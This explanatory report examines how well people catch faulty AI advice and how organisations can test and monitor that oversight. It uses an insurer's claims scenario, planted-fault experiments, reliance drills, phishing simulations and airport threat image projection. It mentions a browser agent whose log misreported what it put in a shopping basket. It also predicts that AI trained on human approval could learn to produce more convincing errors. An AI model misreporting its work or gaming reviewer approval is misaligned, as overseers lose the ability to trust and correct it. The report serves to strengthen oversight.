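| Experiment 2 (198 adults) | about 30% | about 17% with a general warning | – |
| Experiment 3 (243 adults) | 35% | 32% with the same warning | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warnings caused almost no extra errors on the pictures that the AI had labelled correctly, where every group's error rate was only 1% to 2%. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. However, the difference between the groups given those two wordings was not statistically significant, so the evidence for this recommendation is weak.

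The general warning told people that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. It clearly helped in the second experiment but made little difference in the third. When the two experiments are pooled, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. This benefit is modest compared with the harm the AI caused in the third experiment, where people working without the AI hardly ever made the mistake.

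Participants then classified more pictures without the AI. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24% of the pictures with the critical mixture, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's bias, mainly because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

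Being unaware of the AI's errors does not explain why people followed it. In the first experiment, the group with no information estimated that 22% of the labels were wrong, fairly close to the true figure of 17%, yet made the most mistakes.

Other evidence on warnings is less favourable. In a randomised trial reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that such warnings failed. In the face-matching experiment, a lower stated accuracy helped people when predictions were wrong but hurt them when predictions were right. A general warning doesn't identify which hints are faulty, so it can help people tell good hints from faulty ones only if it leads them to a check that works. It may do so when they can check by looking at the colour of some cells, but when checking is hard, they can only become more suspicious or ignore the warning.

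### Confidence signals and the nudge trial

A confidence signal is more specific because it marks particular hints as doubtful. The Lahore researchers tested one after planted errors misled physicians in their first trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to one of two displays. Each physician diagnosed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

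The control group saw only the recommendation. The other group also saw two nudges, small changes to the display that leave people free to decide. One nudge stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a rating of the recommendation for that case, with a coloured light, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

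Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which display the physician had used. Physicians with the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). This is good evidence that the two nudges together improved performance when half the recommendations were wrong.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over three vignettes with sound AI recommendations and three with faulty ones. If the nudges had no effect on scores when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was faulty. If they made physicians distrust sound advice and lowered those scores by five points, they raised scores on the faulty advice by about 20 points. In a hospital whose AI is wrong in one case out of ten, the nudges would raise the average score by about 1.5 points under the first assumption and lower it by 2.5 points under the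 second.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the coloured light. The light seems more likely to have helped, since only the light distinguished one recommendation from another. However, in the second ship experiment, confidence estimates shown next to the aid's advice brought no benefit. Those estimates reflected how difficult the situation was, whereas the physicians got something closer to a second opinion on the recommendation itself.

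Planted errors may make such a signal look more reliable than it is. Three language models may spot a mistake that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer, but be less likely to spot one they would have made themselves. Suppose handlers accept 20% of faulty hints with a red light and 60% of those without. If the light turns red for 80% of the planted faults, handlers accept 28% of them and the feature passes. If it turns red for only 40% of the AI's real errors, they accept 44% in daily use. The insurer can check how often the light turns red for real errors without participants, by running the signal on the 100 it has already collected.

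### Explanations

An explanation could help people catch a fault by showing them what to check. It can also make the fault more convincing. For example, the explanation for the faulty hint on claim A07, "Cover began on 1 March, so the policy was in force", sounds fine unless the handler looks at the policy.

Explanations have accordingly had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it, and note that the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on joint performance. There is also no clear evidence that CORA's citations, the nurses' annotations or the clinicians' X-ray card helped people reject wrong advice.

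Telling people beforehand how an aid works may instead help them predict when it will fail. The ship experiment offers some support for this, although the aid had also changed. Its participants also had more to gain from trusting the aid, since people in the earlier study had followed it too rarely. Handlers who already accept most faulty hints might need to trust their aid less.

### Questions that force thought

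A "cognitive forcing function" is anything that makes people stop and think before they can continue, such as a pause, a checklist or a compulsory question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe work by Buçinca and colleagues in which these measures reduced over-reliance on single recommendations more than explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this also works for the plans that AI tools now show before or alongside their output. They had 214 people review AI work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Each task came with a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps) and carried it into the draft. The other two plans were sound.

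Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's questions, then rated it again and wrote feedback. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only pressed a button to proceed. The researchers counted an error as caught if the feedback identified it.

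People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who asked "what if" accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one in over-reliance. Neither question did significantly better than the plain button, which is the comparison a product team needs. Rejection of sound drafts and overall workload did not differ significantly.

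When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45), although the assumptions group ranked first before adjustment. The adjustment also reversed the order of the tasks, with feedback more accurate on the flawed drafts than on the sound ones. Both contradictions would disappear if Ghosh and colleagues had swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback in the adjusted analysis, and the corrected analysis would then favour the assumptions question. Until someone resolves this, the experiment doesn't justify adding either question to a product.

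A team shouldn't choose a remedy by asking users which they prefer. People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than people who did just one, but did not catch significantly more errors. The insurer should also count the time a remedy takes, since even a forced check that works can cost more than it saves when faults are rare.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Someone who knows the AI's answer may look mainly for evidence that supports it, a tendency called confirmation bias. A possible remedy is to have the AI argue for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this with 192 people. Each person got four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model and then answered again. Half of them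 first read the model's arguments for both answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, below the 75% the model scored alone. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but their improvement did not differ significantly. When the model's own answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated. However, people who had read both arguments gave less accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right.

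People had much more time in the second study, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each over several weeks. Before researching each question, all of them saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could investigate to check its answer.

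Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. Ten people who did the research without any AI also got 73%, but the group was small enough that the comparison is only rough. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A handler who confirms the driver's name and the date of the accident might likewise feel that they have checked the hint, without having looked at the start of cover.

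The list was part of the problem, because experts judged that only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, in which people earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Both studies used models from 2023, so they can't show how people would fare against today's more capable and convincing models.

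### Which remedies have support

The remedies differ more in how well people could check the answer than in how clever they are. In the tissue task, anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake, and a warning that only encouraged people to look helped somewhat. The freelancers had 20 minutes and internet access, but lacked the knowledge to judge what they found. Knowledge may also explain why an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and left the rest to the model, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

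There is modest support for a general warning on tasks where people can check the AI's answer quickly and reliably, and little support elsewhere. One trial, in which physicians judged written cases with planted errors, supports giving a signal for the individual case. Showing both sides may help on hard two-choice questions when the AI is wrong, but it hasn't improved accuracy overall. The evidence for compulsory questions is better for single recommendations than for long plans and drafts. The evidence here doesn't justify assuming that explanations or AI-written research advice will help.

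Studies also disagree because they compare different things. Outperforming another remedy, as the assumptions question did, is easier than outperforming the plain design. A remedy that makes people more cautious will look good in a test where half the advice is wrong, but may do harm where only 2% of the advice is wrong.

Claims handling is closer to the tissue task than to the legal questions, because the deciding fact is on a page in the file and nearly everyone found it when told to look. That favours showing the policy page next to the hint over adding a warning or a list of questions. None of these experiments tested that change, though, so the insurer still has to run the retest. It should also decide beforehand how many redesigns it will try. If five versions all have a true miss rate of exactly 35%, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 12%.

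## What a pass shows about oversight in actual work

Suppose a later version of the claims feature passes its test. Eighty handlers saw four faulty hints each, drawn from 80 different faults, and accepted 25% of them, with a 95% interval from 18% to 32%. The whole interval is below the managers' limit of 35%. Stated in full, the finding is:

Handlers accepted about 25% of silent faults while deciding 20 motor claims in two hours. They had at least six months' experience and knew they were in a study. One hint in five was wrong, and the faults resembled errors this version of the AI had made on last year's claims.

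The managers' promise was about ordinary working weeks. The top of the interval is only three percentage points below the limit, so the managers could break their promise if those weeks differ even slightly from the session.

### From the session to an ordinary week

Most of the differences between the test and actual work probably make the test result too favourable. Faults will be half as common at work as in the test, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. The smaller group tested at the natural fault rate can show how large this effect is over two hours, but not over a year.

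Workload matters too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security work, cites a study of airport screeners who looked for prohibited items in X-ray images of bags. When workload was high, they began to find fewer items after ten minutes. The drop was only 2% at first but grew faster as the shift went on. The insurer's session lasts two hours and includes letters and phone notes, so it tests oversight under the workload of a normal morning but not of the week after a storm, when claims double.

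The effect of months of habit is harder to estimate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who leave work to an AI get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they read, the skills they need to check its work. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to AI agents. If this is right, handlers who decided claims by hand until last month will do better in a test than they will after two years of using the AI.

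The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from self-reports and early studies of other tasks, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That reply is weaker for the claims feature, which gives one verdict at a time. Handlers might even get better at spotting its mistakes, but only if they find out which hints were wrong, and they seldom do.

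Handlers may check the AI more carefully in real work than in the test, because a bad decision can lose a customer money and the handler can be blamed for it. In the film experiment, people with a few cents at stake resisted the AI's wrong answers slightly more often. But handlers may also have a target for the number of claims they close, which could make them check less carefully, so the overall effect could go either way.

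People who know they are being tested probably perform better than they do in ordinary work. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, has its local staff organise covert tests in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item past the screeners. In fiscal year 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the congressional audit office, says that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. The size of the gap is classified. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The insurer's handlers all know they are being tested, even if they don't know which hints are faulty.

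The test also left out faults that nobody foresaw, because the team modelled its 80 faults on mistakes it had already seen. Suppose 20% of the feature's errors in use are of a new kind, such as confusing two customers with the same name, and handlers accept 80% of those. The overall miss rate is then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 80%, or 36%, so the promise fails even though handlers are as careful as they were in the test.

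An update to the AI could raise or lower the miss rate. Suppose the current version gives 1,000 faulty hints a month and handlers accept 250 of them. A new version gives only 500, but they are more convincing and handlers accept 200. Customers are better off, but the miss rate has risen from 25% to 40% and the managers' promise is no longer true.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how updates could make faults steadily more convincing. Developers commonly use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If handlers accept 91% of correct hints and 25% of faulty ones, about 3% of the hints they approve are wrong, and those are the errors they found believable. An AI trained to get approval might produce more of them. This is a prediction, but the insurer can easily avoid the risk by not treating a handler's approval as proof that a hint was correct.

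### When an agent does the work

A handler can compare the claims feature's verdict with a page of the policy, but an agent may search, edit files and run programs for an hour before anyone looks at the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot cover such work, because developers build agents to choose their own steps and nobody can list every sequence in advance. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single answers.

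What people do when they oversee agents is quite different from what a tester might assume. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with one of four shortcuts:

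- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked fine.

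Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some developers were stricter with important work, and one approved every line himself. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the researchers' company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks give people more to review and probably more reason to skim.

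The interviews suggest where to plant faults in a test of an agent. If people read the agent's plan, the tester can have the agent depart from it in one step. If they rely on automatic tests, the fault should pass those tests, as the silent faults in the coding study did. A test that makes people read every step would measure oversight that the developers interviewed seldom practised.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed twelve employees of a technology company as each gave three tasks to an agent that used a web browser for them. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of every action and screenshots, and could step in at any time. Even so, 16 of the 31 attempts completed without technical problems had a wrong result.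 One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, but the basket contained two.

The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In a further study with 12 people, participants found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display (*g* = 0.85). A company that measured only speed and confidence would have recorded a clear improvement. With so few participants, these figures are rough, and a moderate gain in accuracy is still possible.

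### Why test at all

Since most of these differences make the test easier than the job, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Handlers accepted 55% of faulty hints with the original feature, and the lower end of the interval was 43%. To keep the promise in daily work, they would have to do at least eight points better than in the test, even though faults would be rarer, the work would be heavier and nobody would be running a study. Real stakes would have to improve their performance enormously to make up for this. The managers can therefore withdraw the promise based on the test alone, if the planted faults were no harder to find than the AI's own.

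Testing also reveals problems while they are still easy to fix, including some that an average hides, as in the first mammography trial.

One argument against basing approval on a pass is that the test measures people and software only once, and both will change. Relying on a pass can also weaken other protections. If the insurer had planned for team leaders to review large refusals but cancelled that review because handlers passed, customers might end up worse off than without the test. A team that needs a pass also has a reason to choose easy faults. The TSA's local testers, who were assessing their own airports, got better results than the contractor did. An insurer's product team is in a similar position when it tests its own feature.

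A pass therefore supports a limited release better than a permanent one. The insurer could start with claims below £1,000, keep the review of refusals, and let the approval lapse when the AI changes substantially. It then needs to check whether handlers still catch faults once the feature is part of their routine.

### Reliance drills

One way to check oversight in actual work is to keep planting faults after release. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations occasionally and secretly put a mistake into the AI advice that employees receive. Employees pass the drill if they reject the mistake and fail if they try to act on it, in which case the organisation steps in before any harm results.

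They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, which is narrower than accepting a wrong hint. Like relative self-reliance (RSR), this definition leaves out claims that the handler would have got wrong anyway. A drill cannot show whether a single claim meets the definition, because nobody sees what the handler would have decided without the hint. The best an organisation can do is plant faulty hints in tasks that its employees normally get right.

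Hunter and colleagues set out five steps, which they illustrate with doctors who use an AI to draft emails to patients:

1. **Choose the mistake.** It must not be too obvious, but must make the advice worse than the person's own work would be. For the emails, any error that could harm a patient's health is serious enough. Staff can edit the text by hand, or instruct the language model to mislead.
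2. **Assess the risk.** A drill on patient emails is fairly safe if the program can stop the message from leaving and doctors can suspend drills when something is urgent.
3. **Run the drill.** In the example, about one email in a thousand contains a planted error.
4. **Look for harm.** The organisation checks that no mistake got out, explains the drill to the people involved, and watches for anxiety, low morale and excessive distrust of the AI.
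5. **Correct over-reliance.** The organisation starts with a warning, then moves on to a course for people who keep failing. If many people fail, it changes the process or removes the AI.

In the second step, an unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it is also the most dangerous option because someone may act on the error before anyone can stop them. Emergencies, irreversible decisions and time pressure increase the danger. Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for the command of nuclear weapons and would use a separate training environment instead. At the insurer, a live drill is acceptable only if the program can hold the payment or refusal letter until the handler has decided the claim again with the correct hint.

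The harm to morale could also spoil the measurement. Employees who feel their employer may trick them at any moment might reject sound advice, or turn to an AI tool the company does not monitor. The drill would then record fewer failures even though the work had got worse.

Hunter and colleagues outlined a trial but did not report running one. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions in an hour without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. Such a trial could show whether drills reduce over-reliance, but not whether people who catch planted errors also catch real ones, which an organisation needs to know before it uses drills as a measure. Two years later, Mitchell and colleagues still list planted errors, which they call canaries, among mechanisms whose best use needs further work. Two older practices have been used long enough to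 provide field data.

### Simulated phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies send their employees harmless imitations and record who clicks. Hunter and colleagues describe drills as a more general form of this practice.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. They sent some of those who fell for a simulated phishing email straight to a web page that explained what they had missed and offered further training. This did not make employees more resistant, and even seemed to make them more likely to fall for later emails. It may have given them a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. A drill followed by a friendly explanation could have the same effect on claims handlers.

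The employees also had a button for reporting suspicious emails, which they used throughout the study to uncover hundreds of real phishing campaigns that nobody had identified before. This shows that a workforce can catch real attacks collectively. But the study's four research questions did not include whether the people who clicked on simulated emails were the ones who fell for real attacks.

Past behaviour predicts how people will respond to the next simulated phishing email. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. However, they estimate that the click and the training page it triggered caused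 between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of the gap, and the higher figure would be about two-thirds of it.

The next click was also more predictable when the two emails used similar tricks. A handler's response to a planted wrong date may therefore help predict their response to other wrong dates, but not to a missing amendment. The data contain only simulated emails, so they can't show whether either response carries over to a real attack.

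Click rates also depend on which email the tester chooses. Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found that emails rated as harder to recognise drew more clicks. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) found that the story in the email predicted dangerous responses but its rated difficulty did not. Limited-time offers were among the most effective stories. The insurer should therefore plant the same mix of faults each month.

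A planted case can also change behaviour by reminding people that such cases exist. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) separates this reminder from two other parts of phishing training, the knowledge in the material and the fear of consequences. The reminder helps a company that wants fewer mistakes, but it is a source of error when a company wants to measure how careful its staff are without drills.

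### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have the better evidence. Many use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag. The screener presses a button when they see a suspicious item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without it. TIP keeps screeners used to seeing weapons and records how many they find. In the European Union, screeners who find too few must have extra training.

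Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared these records with covert tests at a European airport, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. The data covered nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners over four years, and 1,184 covert tests of some of the same screeners. The odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's threat image projection (TIP) score.

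Screeners found the real item in 79% of the covert tests. Given that average, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that a screener one standard deviation above the mean on TIP would find about 85% of real items, and one a standard deviation below would find about 72%. TIP therefore helps tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. But screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so their TIP scores overstated how well they found real items.

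Part of the reason may be that the false items are sometimes easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images containing false items. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for instance because an item seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would put it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the system had put the item among loose belongings in a tray, but 8% when it had put the item inside a bag. The insurer's equivalent would be a planted sentence that does not fit the rest of the hint.

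Detection depended more on how hard the covert test was than on who was screening. Buser and colleagues give enough of their statistical model to calculate that, in its baseline situation, an average screener would find 82% of items in the simplest tests and 35% in the most complex. The complexity ratings may exaggerate this difference, because the airport's staff reviewed them after seeing whether the screener had found the item. Still, if real faults tend to be the hard ones, people could miss many of them despite a good average on planted cases.

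This evidence comes closest to showing that catching planted cases predicts catching real ones, but the covert tests were also planted, even though they used real weapons and bombs. Nobody knows how many actual threats screeners missed. The data also come from only one airport. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

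TIP also shows how many planted cases it takes to judge a person. When screeners found fewer than 90% of the projected items, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A reliability of 0.9, preferable when the score can affect someone's job, took between 357 and 728 images. The number needed grew over the four years as average scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images.

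Reliance drills would produce far fewer cases. Suppose 100 handlers share the insurer's 10,000 claims a month, and one claim in a thousand contains a planted fault. Each handler would see a planted fault about once every ten months, so collecting 100 cases per handler would take about 83 years. The whole department would see 120 a year, enough to estimate a miss rate of 25% to within about eight percentage points. Drills at this rate can help the insurer judge the system, but not individual handlers.

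That would probably also be better for morale. The TSA's web page *Covert Testing* says such tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures and technology, not to catch an officer who misses something. But GAO reports that screeners who fail must retrain before they return to their duties, so they may see the purpose differently. The insurer can avoid giving its staff that impression by reporting drill results only for the whole department.

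Drills cannot replace other checks. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it added no fake threat. Similarly, a handler who reports a doubtful hint and learns that it was not planted might conclude that the hint was correct.

### Checking the prediction after release

To find out whether its test was right, the insurer has to measure what handlers do with the AI's real errors, most directly through an audit. Each month, two senior handlers each decide the same 300 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the hint or the original decision. At a fault rate of 10%, about 30 of these claims will have had a faulty hint. After four months the team will have about 120, as many as drills would provide in a year. At ten minutes per claim for each senior handler, the audit takes 100 hours a month.

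The sample must be random, because auditing only the claims that customers complain about would miss customers who never realised that the insurer had wrongly refused them. An audit can also find kinds of error that were not in the test, which drills cannot do because someone has to think of a fault before planting it.

Before release, the team should write down what it expects to see. Here are invented predictions for the version that passed:

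| What to record each month | Prediction from the test | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hints accepted (audit) | 25% | Above 35%, the promise is broken |
| Hints that are wrong (audit) | 10% | The AI or the claims have changed |
| All hints rejected (log) | 16% | Handlers are checking less, or the AI has improved |
| Minutes to a decision (log) | 5.5 | Handlers have become faster, or are skipping checks |
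| Correct decisions on claims without a hint | 70% | Handlers are losing or gaining skill |

The share of hints rejected can fall for several reasons. The predicted 16% assumes that 10% of hints are faulty and that handlers reject 9% of right hints and 75% of faulty ones, as they did in the test (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 75%). If the figure falls to 12%, the AI may simply be making half as many mistakes. If it falls to 6%, a better AI cannot be the whole explanation, because handlers who behaved as they did in the test would reject 9% of hints even if all of them were right. They may have become better at recognising right hints or they may have stopped reading, and only the audit can show which.

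Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs of this kind. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same. People may spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The insurer could check whether handlers open more documents for a claim of £20,000 than for one of £200. The last row of the table comes from their recommendation that people regularly do some of the work without AI. Having each handler process a few claims without AI each month would maintain their skills and keep the unaided baseline up to date.

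These records are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may be tempted to use them to rate individuals. That would make the figures much less useful, because a handler who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave a claim open for three more minutes without reading it. The insurer should keep speed and rejection rates out of personal appraisals and rely mainly on the audit, whose results handlers can improve only by deciding claims correctly.

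The team should also decide beforehand what will trigger a new test, such as a new version of the AI or a kind of error that makes up more than a few per cent of the faults in the audit. If the audit's whole interval is above 35%, the managers have to withdraw the promise and restore a second review while the team looks for the cause.

Somebody has to be responsible for reading the results. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports sent the TSA no TIP data. GAO found that the TSA had no process for checking whether all airports had reported, and did not analyse the results it received for national trends.
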